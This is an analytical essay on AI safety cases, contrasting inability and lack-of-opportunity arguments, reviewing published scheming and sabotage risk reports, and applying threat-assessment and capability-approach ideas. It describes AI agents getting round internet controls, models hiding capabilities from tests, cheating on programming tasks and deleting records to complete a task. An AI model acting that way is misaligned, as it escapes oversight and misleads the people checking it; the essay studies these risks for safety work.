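Here, *A* is making a bank transfer. To support the claim that the harm requires *A*, the programmer must think through the ways money could leave the firm. The claim would be false if the model could change the account number on a supplier's bill, because the owner would then make the transfer herself. To support the claim that the model would fail, he could give it the code and a practice copy of the bank's website, help it as much as he can, and see whether it still fails. Someone could defeat this second claim by finding better instructions or software for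 the model, by training it further, or by showing that it failed on purpose. The argument therefore holds, regardless of the firm's permissions, until the model changes or people learn to get more out of it.

The remark about the phone belongs to a lack-of-opportunity argument:

1. The harm requires the system to perform *A*.
2. *A* requires a condition *C*.
3. The deployment lacks *C*.
4. The deployment will go on lacking *C* for as long as anyone relies on this argument.
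5. Therefore, the system will not cause the harm in this deployment.

The programmer can support this argument without testing the model's competence. He needs to check the bank's rules, where the codes go and which accounts the model can open. The argument may hold for years or only for hours. It fails if the bank lets small payments through without a code, if the bank also sends the code to an email address that the model can read, or if the owner gets tired of approving payments and hands the code over.

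The claim that the deployment will *continue* to lack the code is the hardest to support, because it is partly about the model. The model could ask the owner for the code and invent a good reason. To rule this out, the programmer has to claim either that the model could not persuade the owner or that it would not try. So a lack-of-opportunity argument usually includes a smaller inability argument, about obtaining *C*, or a claim about the model's propensities.

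### How sure "it would fail" has to be

In ordinary speech, someone who succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts can't do it. That standard is much too lenient for safety. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe during the *deployment window*, the period that the safety case covers. Suppose a system will have 1,000 independent chances to perform *A*, tries every time and succeeds with probability *p*. The probability of at least one success is

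1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

To keep this below 0.1%, *p* has to be below about one in a million. Nobody could show that *p* is that low by simply repeating the test. When a system fails all of *n* independent tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*, so the evaluator would need about three million failures in a row.

Developers can instead test easier versions of the task to look for what Clymer and colleagues call a *margin of safety*. If a model cannot find a weakness in a system even when told where to look, it is probably a long way from carrying out a whole cyberattack alone. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption that a model capable of the attack would also pass the easier test.

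Evaluators make the same assumption when they use *proxy tasks* in place of actions that are too dangerous to test. Clymer and colleagues consider the danger that an AI system earns money on the internet and copies itself until it has considerable resources. Their example of a proxy task is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A model that is too incompetent to open an account probably couldn't do the rest. But if the website blocks automated visitors, failing to open an account isn't evidence that the model is incompetent.

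### Failing without an opportunity

Suppose the firm's owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is able to make a bank transfer. She lets it work for a month without the code, and it makes no transfers. She should still think the chance is 50%, because even a competent model could not have made a transfer without the code.

Now suppose she supplies the code on the practice website and asks for a transfer. A competent model would succeed nine times in ten, and an incompetent one never would. If the model fails, the rule for updating on evidence is

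odds that it is able, after the failure = odds before × P(failure if able) / P(failure if unable).

The fraction is 0.1/1, so her even odds become one to ten, and the probability that the model is able falls from 50% to about 9%. After a second independent failure, it is about 1%. In the month without the code, the fraction was 1/1 and would have stayed 1/1 however long she waited.

The month's records may still provide other evidence. If they show that the model filled in the payment form perfectly and stopped when asked for a code, she has learned that it tried to make a payment and that it is fairly competent.

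For the same reason, a long record without accidents supports an inability claim only to the extent that the system had chances to cause one. A developer who has always run a model without internet access can't cite its clean record as evidence that the model is incapable of attacking other computers.

### Infants, prisoners and honest men

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond.

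| Type of argument | Why the robber will not steal the diamond | The corresponding claim about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | He is an infant | They could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | He is in jail | They could not cause one under the developer's restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | He does not steal | They could cause one but will not |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | Credible AI advisers judge them safe |

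Clymer and colleagues' inability argument is a version of the one above. Their trustworthiness argument concerns the system's propensities, and their deference argument relies on an adviser's judgment, which might be based on any of the other reasons.

Lack-of-opportunity arguments are one kind of control argument. Others rely on restrictions such as monitoring, which can make an action more likely to fail without making it impossible to attempt. The jail example also shows why control arguments depend on ability. A prisoner has no opportunity to steal the diamond only if he can't break out, and Clymer and colleagues say that developers should argue for this kind of claim the same way they argue for inability.

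They expect developers to rely on inability first and to move down the table as systems improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar forecast. Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence, but weak in how well they extend to more powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably do some dangerous things too, such as supporting itself on the internet. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that control arguments will eventually fail too, because they also need the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold.

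### Stolen and released weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can run the model wherever they like. The invoice firm still has its phone code, so its own deployment is as safe as before. But the developer can no longer argue that the model will cause no harm anywhere because every deployment lacks some necessary condition, since someone running a copy can supply the missing condition.

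A sound inability argument still holds if the weights are stolen, because it already accounts for what a thief could do with the system. Clymer and colleagues ask a *red team*, testers who play the attacker, to look for strategies that would work if the system were unrestricted, for example because its weights were public. The system must fail the proxy tasks even after the testers have fine-tuned it to pass them. Control arguments, by contrast, require the weights to be secure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same contrast between the claim that a model is incapable however people modify or use it and the claim that it is capable but restricted, and that nobody will steal its weights.

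A sound argument needs more than tests of a chatbot with its content filter switched on. It also has to cover versions of the model that a thief has trained further.

An inability argument can also become false over time, because new scaffolding can make an old model more capable. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers either leave enough margin for such advances or watch for them and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, so an inability argument for publishing weights needs a margin large enough for every improvement people might make while copies of the model still exist.

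Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, offer a calculation that makes the effect of theft easier to see. *Scheming* is their word for a system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. They write the probability that it leads to an unacceptable outcome as

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

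Suppose the three factors are 50%, 10% and 1%, for a total of 0.05%. If the last factor is low because the model is incompetent, theft may leave the total unchanged. If it is low only because of the developer's restrictions, it might rise to 40% once the thief removes them, raising the total to 2%. Before the theft, the total would have been the same in both safety cases.

### Missing affordances and growing autonomy

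Balesni and colleagues mention in a footnote that a developer doesn't always need tests to argue for inability. We know from GPT-2's architecture and training data that it cannot process audio. The claim that a system cannot attack anyone online because it has no internet access rests instead on a missing affordance. Balesni and colleagues warn that such claims become harder to defend as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could obtain the affordance without its deployer intending to provide it. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when they got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

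Autonomy weakens the lack-of-opportunity argument, because a system that has no internet connection today may be able to obtain one. A missing affordance still makes the deployment somewhat safer, since the system may fail to obtain it and people may notice the attempt. But checking the list of connections is no longer enough, and the developer also needs evidence about whether the system could obtain a new one.

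Balesni and colleagues' classification shows how easy it is to conflate the two kinds of argument. They say a developer can argue from "scheming inability" if the model cannot reason about scheming at all, or if it cannot do so in the intended deployment, for instance because the deployment doesn't let it produce intermediate text. In the second case, the model may have the general ability to scheme but no opportunity to use it. If the developer later gives the model a private notepad to improve its work, the argument fails, even though the model's competence hasn't changed.

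### An inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. According to the safety case, a scheming model could cause such harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic *situational awareness*, roughly an understanding of what it is and how people oversee it. DeepMind cites tests as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

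Six reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises its clarity but lists many *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step in an argument. The most damaging ones concern whether the harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything. According to the reviewers, the harm came from privileged access to important systems and the failure of ordinary checks.

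The Knight Capital example is weaker than they suggest, because they define severe harm as including losses above $1 billion, and Knight lost $460 million. CrowdStrike's update qualifies, since it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. It shows that one change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, and a scheming model with the same access might need to make only one. But both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would get past the same checks.

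A test of situational awareness may show that a model cannot work out how its developer monitors it. That inability is irrelevant if the deployment gives the model a document that explains the monitoring.

The reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" in the safety case meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffolding, memory and tools. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. An inability claim has to hold in every circumstance the system may plausibly meet, and nobody can check that without knowing what the system includes and where it will run.

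The reviewers also ask how long the safety case is supposed to last. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to increase the same abilities that the safety case describes as missing. They think the case should state what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try to reuse DeepMind's argument for an imaginary customer, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They sort the defeaters into those about inability and those about control, and favour dropping the inability branch. This seems sensible for RobotCorp. It can decide who checks the agent's code and which robots receive it, but it is badly placed to establish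 what the model could do at its best, and developers do not currently give customers component safety cases to build on.

Relying on control has its own timing problems. Barrett and colleagues consider how long RobotCorp would take to respond after detecting a problem, whether the agent's capabilities might grow in the meantime, and what happens to code already in robots on factory floors. Shutting off the agent would remove its opportunity to write more bad code, but any it had already written would remain in the robots.

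Feakins and colleagues object to arguing from tests at the time of deployment. They say aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash. They think a safety case should cover a system from the start of its development until people stop using it. A lack-of-opportunity argument most needs to be kept up to date in this way, because any change in access can defeat it.

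### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*

 on the model Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argues that the risk of the model sabotaging an organisation that uses it is "very low but not negligible". It rests on four claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses one by one.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of claim | METR's view |
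|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Propensity | Agrees |
| An assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Propensity | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Inability | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing monitoring and security | Inability, under restrictions | Agrees |

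The claims are less independent than they look in the table. Finding no dangerous goals in a model is good evidence that it has none only if it could not have hidden them. Part of the argument about propensity therefore depends on the inability claim that METR doubts.

METR's doubts are mostly about how Anthropic supported that kind of claim. The main evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do autonomously was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR doesn't expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. Anthropic also tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It regarded the score as roughly the best the model could do, because the model had a completely hidden place to write its reasoning. METR thinks that further training could have raised the score. The hidden notepad gave the model a better opportunity, but an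 inability claim also has to allow for improvements in competence. (Anthropic later told METR that these experiments had flaws and that the model probably performs worse than reported.)

METR still agrees with the overall conclusion, but says it would be less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record is mainly evidence about uses in which the model had an opportunity to do serious damage.

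Anthropic considers whether its model might sabotage research at another AI developer. METR suggests that the report state as a premise what it now leaves unstated, that no other major developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that gives the model greater opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic, perhaps because of weaker safeguards. If another developer began to do so, the argument would become much weaker even if the model stayed the same.

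The wider Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)

 covers four threats and rates each of them. Its grounds for reassurance differ from one threat to the next.

| Threat | Main ground for reassurance | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | Propensity, with some inability and monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up dangerously | Inability | Very low |
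| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | For Opus 4.6, restrictions on what users can get from it | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Inability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Tests show that Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry, so for known weapons Anthropic relies on safeguards instead of claiming that the model is ignorant. It filters conversations as they happen, vets the users it exempts from those filters, and protects the weights from theft. The argument is that a would-be attacker has no opportunity to get the model's help. For new types of weapon, Anthropic judges that the model could not yet give well-resourced groups meaningful help. This inability claim comes with the worst of the four ratings, so an argument from inability is not automatically more reassuring than one from lack of opportunity.

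METR was less satisfied with the inability claim about automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the second of two versions published in May, concludes that the risk report does not adequately support its own conclusion. This is a criticism of the argument and doesn't imply that the model could automate the research.

Anthropic (2025) sorted its evidence in a similar way in an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4. For each route to catastrophe, the report stated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its propensities, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and other factors. The evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that need long, reliable and undetected work, but less so about harms that a single action could cause. A single action can do a lot of harm, as CrowdStrike's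 update did.

By August 2026, some of the evidence had weakened. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's new report raised the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. A test that a model passes easily can't show where the model's ability ends, so these tests no longer support an inability claim. The post also says that Anthropic's classifiers, the filters meant to deny attackers the model's help, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. During those months, a premise of the form "the deployment lacks *C*" may have been false while everyone relied on it.

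The August report's argument about misalignment starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. If so, more tests of the same kind in which a model showed no such capabilities would add little evidence.

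### Rules for models and rules for deployments

If safety can depend on either competence or opportunity, regulators and companies have to decide whether to apply their rules to the model or to its use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that safety is not a property of a model. Their view has considerable merit. A charity or a fraudster may use a model to write persuasive emails, and the emails may be almost identical. We could not learn from testing the model alone which of them will use it.

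The 2025 framework by Stix and colleagues also focuses on how a system is used. They argue that we understand too little about which capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control, but that we can already manage a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The *deployment context* is the system's intended use and the environment it runs in. A deployer should ask whether that context is high-stakes, such as a power grid or a military system, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It should then ask whether the task needs each affordance, list every action the affordance would make possible, and grant only the permissions the task requires.

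This is good advice for the invoice firm. The model needs the invoice program to do its job, but not the owner's email, where the bank codes might arrive. The firm can follow the advice now, without knowing how good the model is at using websites.

The framework is weak in the same way as any lack-of-opportunity argument, because opportunities tend to grow. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access, and they warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting it. They predict society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have, or could acquire, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

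This is the main reason for setting thresholds on the model's capabilities instead. A developer can test a model before customers connect it to systems the developer doesn't know about. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. If the last model tested was below a warning threshold set below that level, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test will also remain below the critical level. A developer can apply such a rule without predicting every setting in which the model will be used. But the rule may also restrict a capable model in settings where it could do no harm, and it doesn't protect against harms that require only modest ability and extensive access.

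Companies can also change their thresholds. thezvi expects that if a model crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to keep their original commitments, since a threshold hardly constrains a company that changes it whenever a model reaches it.

Clymer and colleagues also sketch a rule that combines both kinds of condition. AI systems are likely to be safe if they cannot replicate autonomously, *or* if their weights are secure and their developers monitor their actions well enough. If a model becomes able to replicate autonomously, the developer has to rely on security and monitoring. If someone then steals the weights, the model no longer counts as safe under the rule.

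The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers both models and deployments. It treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate, and it lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately among the sources of such risks. A company that showed only that its model was well-behaved would therefore have addressed one of the three. Listing them separately doesn't settle how much weight each source deserves, or whether a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another.

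It seems reasonable to make whoever can keep a premise true responsible for it. The developer has the weights and can test what the model would do with every kind of help, so it should be responsible for claims of inability. The invoice firm decides who sees the phone code, so it should be responsible for the claim that the model has no opportunity to make payments. This division does not work when a model's weights are public, because some of the people running it may want to cause the harm. The developer has to put any restrictions that depend on it in place before the release.

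## Means, motive and opportunity in threat assessment

A safety case concerns one system and one use. People who assess threats start by asking more broadly who or what might cause harm and how likely that is. They often consider *means* (the skill and equipment to commit a crime), *motive* (a reason to commit it) and *opportunity* (a chance to commit it).

The distinction between means and opportunity resembles the one between ability and opportunity, but the boundary is in a different place. A burglar's crowbar is part of his means, whereas a tennis player's racquet is part of her opportunity rather than her ability. Someone who switches between the two sets of terms could easily count an AI system's internet connection twice or leave it out.

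### From the courtroom to the Cold War

Suppose money disappears overnight from the invoice firm's safe. The bookkeeper knew the combination (means), was badly in debt (motive) and had stayed late (opportunity). Nobody saw him take the money, but a jury could infer that he did from this circumstantial evidence. The evidence doesn't prove it, because the owner's brother may also have known the combination, been in debt and stayed late. The three factors don't carry equal weight. Proof that the bookkeeper was abroad would show that he didn't open the safe himself, however large his debts. Prosecutors in England and the United States generally don't have to prove a motive, although they usually have to prove intent, which here means roughly that he took the money deliberately and dishonestly.

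A trial is held to establish who did something that has already happened, so somebody must have had the means and the opportunity. Threat assessors consider what may happen, and perhaps nobody will ever have both. The same fact can therefore support opposite conclusions. If only the bookkeeper knew the combination to the safe, that is strong evidence against him after a theft, but before any theft it would have reassured the owner.

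The political scientist J. David Singer gave threat assessment its best-known formula in 1958. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, quotes it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Military writers had weighed an enemy's capabilities against its intentions since at least the 1930s, but Singer's version was easy to remember. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a government would stop perceiving a threat if its rival lost either its weapons or its hostile intent. Singer, who was writing about disarmament, wanted to transfer weapons to the custody of the United Nations. In Greenhough's view, the Soviet threat eventually disappeared because the hostile intent did, when the Soviet Union fell.

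In 1998 Richard Betts, another political scientist, gave examples of zero intent and zero capability. British and French submarines could destroy several dozen American cities, but American officials did not worry about them because they knew that neither government intended to attack. Libya and Iran might have wanted to launch a nuclear attack but could not yet do so.

Singer's formula describes *perceived* threat, and an analyst may perceive no threat because she has never heard of the attacker. This is rarely a problem with states, since everyone knows which ones exist, but it is a serious problem with terrorists. In 2006 MI5, the British security service, knew of more than 1,600 people involved in terrorist plots. A year later its new head, Jonathan Evans, reported a quarter more and believed there were about as many again whom the agency had not identified. An AI developer with millions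 of anonymous users is in a similar position.

Sherman Kent, a leading American writer on intelligence analysis, complained that analysts used the word "capability" for three different things: a feasible course of action, a raw strength, and a talent. A course of action is feasible only if there is an opportunity to take it, but someone can have a talent without an opportunity to use it. Some later analysts made opportunity a separate factor and multiplied it by capability and intent. Capability and intent describe the attacker alone, whereas opportunity also depends on the target and on whatever brings attacker and target together.

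In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a crime such as burglary requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian to prevent it. They assume that the offender is able to carry out the crime, so their first condition includes means as well as motive. The guardian is more often a neighbour or someone who happens to be at home than a police officer. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why American crime rates had risen while many of the supposed causes of crime, such as poverty, had eased. They pointed out that more people were spending the day away from home, which left more houses empty, and that valuable goods had become lighter to carry. On their theory, such changes can increase crime even if no more people want to steal.

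### Whose motive and whose means?

When people misuse AI, means, motive and opportunity are often divided between a person and a system. Suppose a firm's bookkeeper wants to divert customers' payments into his own account. He has access to the firm's invoice program but cannot write code. He has the motive and an opportunity, and a language model could supply the means. Neither a background check on the bookkeeper nor a test of the model would reveal both the intent to steal and the ability to write the code.

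Misuse also involves two opportunities, one to get the system's help and one to reach the target. Sharkey and colleagues consider a system that can teach people to build biological weapons. If its developer published the weights, every would-be attacker would have an opportunity to get its help, but would still need materials and somewhere to work.

A system's own tendencies also matter when people misuse it. Sharkey and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but people who got around these refusals showed that it could produce it. Such a refusal is more like one of Cohen and Felson's guardians than a lack of ability.

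A misaligned AI system can cause harm that no person wants, so its propensity to act that way takes the place of a motive. If a model that processes invoices altered account numbers without being asked, we would look for the explanation in its training and instructions rather than in a human motive for fraud, such as the bookkeeper's debts.

| | Misuse | Misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The person's skills and equipment, plus whatever the AI system adds | The system's competence |
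| Motive | The person's reasons | The system's propensity |
| Opportunity | Access to the AI system and to the target | The system's affordances and permissions, with nobody placed to stop it |

In 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues gave an early statement of part of this division. They proposed separate evaluations for a model's dangerous capabilities and for its propensity to use them to cause harm, and called the second kind alignment evaluation. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. This amounts to setting intent at one in Singer's formula.

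Richard Pilch had reached a similar position on bioterrorism in 2004. He began by multiplying vulnerability, capability and intent. But he thought that an open society is always vulnerable, and that analysts have to assume intent because they cannot measure it accurately. That left capability as the only factor that varied. Assuming intent is a reasonable precaution when the harm would be extreme and the motive is hard to observe. But if American officials had assumed it in every case, they would have had to treat British submarines as a threat.

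*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, sorts risks by how they arise. It puts hacking and dangerous uses of science under "malicious use", and loss of control under "malfunctions", along with biased decisions and products that don't work properly. The 2026 edition keeps both headings. The label "malfunction" is useful because a malfunction needs no motive. But it is a little misleading for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, since its owner might see nothing wrong until the harm was done.

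Neither of these divisions treats opportunity as a separate category. The frameworks by Stix and colleagues and by Sharkey and colleagues do, under the heading of affordances. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances.

### Testing the multiplication

Suppose an analyst considers 1,000 deployments of AI systems over a year. She estimates that the chance of a system having the means to cause some serious harm is 0.5, the chance of it having the propensity is 0.1, and the chance of it getting an opportunity is 0.02. If she multiplies them, she gets

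0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001,

so she expects the harm in one deployment out of 1,000.

This is correct only if the three factors are independent. In general, the chance that all three are present is

P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given means and motive).

Suppose means and motive are independent, but a system with both finds an opportunity with a chance of 0.4. The result is then

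0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02,

which is 20 deployments out of 1,000, or twenty times as many.

The analyst's three estimates could all still be right. Fifty of the 1,000 systems have both the means and the propensity, and 20 of those find an opportunity. If none of the other 950 does, exactly 2% of all the systems get an opportunity, as she estimated. Her mistake was to apply this average to the 50 systems, where the actual rate was 40%. From the three separate figures, she could have concluded only that all the factors would coincide in between zero and 20 deployments.

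Multiplying can also go wrong when it includes a factor that the harm doesn't require. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because it would obscure the differences between mechanisms. It points out that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. If an analyst scored autonomy at zero for the bookkeeper's chatbot, which only answers questions, a formula with autonomy as a factor would put the risk at zero. Singer's observation about zero holds only for factors that the harm requires.

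A long list of factors can mislead even if it is correct. If an analyst assigns 0.5 to each of six factors, their product is less than 2%. If she then splits each factor into two similar ones, again at 0.5, the product falls to about 0.02% because she has counted the same uncertainty twice, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

### How one factor changes another

Capable systems are likely to have more opportunities, for several reasons. A capable system can obtain some for itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. People also give it more, because a firm has little reason to connect its accounts to a model that makes mistakes with them. Sharkey and colleagues note that expensive, highly capable systems are likely targets for thieves and are also better able to copy themselves out of a developer's control. In a theft, the system's capability gives the thief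 a motive, and a successful theft creates new opportunities for the system.

Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless describe capabilities and affordances as orthogonal. They are right that the two concepts are distinct, but the two may still be correlated across real deployments. If developers do give their most capable models the most access, an auditor who estimates each factor from the average deployment will underestimate the risk from those models.

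Opportunity can make up for a lack of means. A thief doesn't need to know the combination of a safe that someone has left open. Opportunity can also prompt an action that nobody had planned. A man who has never thought of stealing a bicycle may take an unlocked one to get home on a rainy night. Anyone who had looked for a motive that morning would probably have found nothing to distinguish him from other people.

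An AI system's propensities may depend on its opportunities in the same way. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of programming tasks when the expected answers are hard to find, and in 50% when they are in a file it opens while working. The model has a different propensity to cheat in each situation, so an analyst cannot multiply a single propensity by the chance that the file is present. If she applied the 2% rate to deployments with the file, she would underestimate cheating by a factor of 25. She needs to test the model with the opportunity in place, or with a convincing imitation of it.

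Singer's two factors also affect each other. A government that sees its rival build new missiles will probably raise its estimates of both the rival's strength and the rival's hostile intent. The product of the two estimates then rises faster than either one.

### Can a system have a motive?

Suppose the owner of the invoice firm tells the model to make the year's invoices agree with the bank's records. The model deletes every invoice that doesn't match. The totals now agree, and the firm has lost the evidence that several customers haven't paid.

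The model had a motive for deleting the invoices in the loose sense detectives use when they ask who stood to gain from an act, because the deletion brought its assigned task closer to completion. It would be odd to say that it also had a motive for harming the firm. The loss contributed nothing to the task, and the model would have deleted the invoices just the same if they had been harmless duplicates. Similarly, a clerk who deleted the invoices to finish early would have had a motive for deleting them but not for depriving his employer of the money.

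This looser sense can be useful for prediction. If the model deleted the invoices because that served its task, a model with the same task may also delete other records that don't match, and a different definition of success might stop it. If the model deleted them because it misread a date, changing the goal would not help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that resources and continued operation could help a system complete its task without being final goals. Whether they would help depends on the system and its constraints.

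The word "motive" has the drawback of suggesting hostility. An analyst looking for ill will may overlook the instruction to make the totals agree, which looked harmless to everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that talk of desire, ambition or resentment can make danger seem to depend on a machine becoming hostile in a human way, when danger can also come from badly specified objectives and unsafe institutional incentives.

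"Propensity" avoids suggesting that the model has a motive, and it covers misread dates as well as misdirected efforts. But it explains less. A report that a model deletes mismatched invoices in 30% of cases describes a tendency in the cases tested, which gives little guidance about a new kind of task. So it seems best to use "propensity" for what an evaluator measures, and to ask separately what the behaviour achieved. The answer may involve a person's ordinary motive, as in this example, where only the owner wanted the totals to agree.

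### The triad as a checklist

Someone could defend the triad by saying that these objections take the arithmetic too seriously. Intelligence analysts have mostly used Singer's formula to organise their questions, not to calculate anything. Similarly, a doctor who checks a patient's pulse, temperature and breathing doesn't multiply them, and it doesn't matter to her that a fever also raises the pulse.

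This is a good defence, because a checklist doesn't assume independence and can correct for an analyst's habit of focusing on whichever factor is easiest to observe. Mike McConnell, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2007 that capability had been easy to assess in the Cold War and intent difficult, whereas with terrorists the intent was clear and the capability was hard to determine. An analyst trained on one problem could easily focus on the wrong factor in the other. Long lists also do less damage as checklists than when their items are multiplied together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six conditions for harm by an autonomous system: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. These overlap, but an analyst who considers the same weakness under two headings loses only a little time.

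The checklist still needs two changes before it suits AI. "Who has a motive?" should become "what could lead to this?", so that accidents and badly chosen instructions count. The assessor should also go through the list more than once, because the factors affect one another. The owner of the invoice firm might decide that the model could change an account number, that nothing is likely to make it do so, and that it would seldom get the chance because she reads most invoices herself. She should then ask how often it would get the chance *if* it were both able and inclined to make the change. If the model also chooses which invoices she sees, her answer will be quite different, because it could keep the changed ones from her.

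## The capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum and the word "capability"

Sherman Kent found that intelligence analysts used "capability" to mean three different things. Economists and political philosophers also use the word in a different sense, which comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In their *capability approach*, a capability is roughly a person's real opportunity to live in a certain way, such as in good health or with a say in politics. They use the idea to judge how well people's lives are going and whether a society treats its members justly. Some writers on AI now use this sense alongside the more familiar one, occasionally in the same article.

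### What income and happiness leave out

In *Equality of What?*, a Stanford lecture, Sen (1979) asked what people who care about equality should want to equalise. Utilitarians would divide a fixed amount of income to produce the most total utility, or satisfaction. Sen imagined two people, one of whom is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income.

Suppose there are 100 units of income to share, the second person's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled person's is half that. Equal shares produce utilities of 7.1 and 3.5, for a total of 10.6. The total is highest, at 11.2, when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80. The person who gets less utility from any given income then also has less income. An extra unit of income might instead do more for the disabled person, so Sen doesn't claim that disability always has this effect,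 only that utilitarians have no guarantee against it.

Equalising satisfaction isn't much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011, revised 2020) points out that a disabled person may be easily pleased, in which case this policy would direct resources away from her. People living in deprivation may also lower their expectations to cope. If everyone has the same income, someone who has to buy a wheelchair has less left for everything else and still can't enter a building that has only stairs.

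Sen proposes comparing what people are able to do and be. A *functioning* is something that a person actually does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, which requires having everything one would need to achieve it if one wanted to. A woman may have a legal right to vote and still lack the capability because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Another woman may live next door to a polling station but lack the capability because her country does not allow women to vote. In the terms used for AI systems, the first woman lacks an affordance and the second lacks permission.

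Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, repeats Sen's best-known example. A fasting person and a starving person have the same nutritional functioning, because neither is eating enough. But the fasting person could eat, so the two have different capabilities.

It also matters which functionings a person can achieve together. The encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could take a job that would feed the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but could not do both. A list of the parent's abilities would not reveal the problem, since the parent may be good at each.

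### The bicycle and the road

The same resource helps some people more than others. A bicycle can get its owner to work faster than walking, but only if she can ride it and has somewhere to ride. In the capability approach, *conversion factors* are the features that determine how much functioning a person can get from a resource. Personal conversion factors include the bicycle owner's fitness and whether she has learned to cycle. Social ones include whether other people will let a woman cycle, and environmental ones include the climate and the state of the roads.

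Ortrud Leßmann, drawing on Sen, separates having a bicycle from being able to ride it. Let *X* be the set of bundles of goods a person can obtain, and *F* the set of ways in which she is able to use them. The functionings open to her are then

{ *f*(*x*) : *x* is in *X* and *f* is in *F* }.

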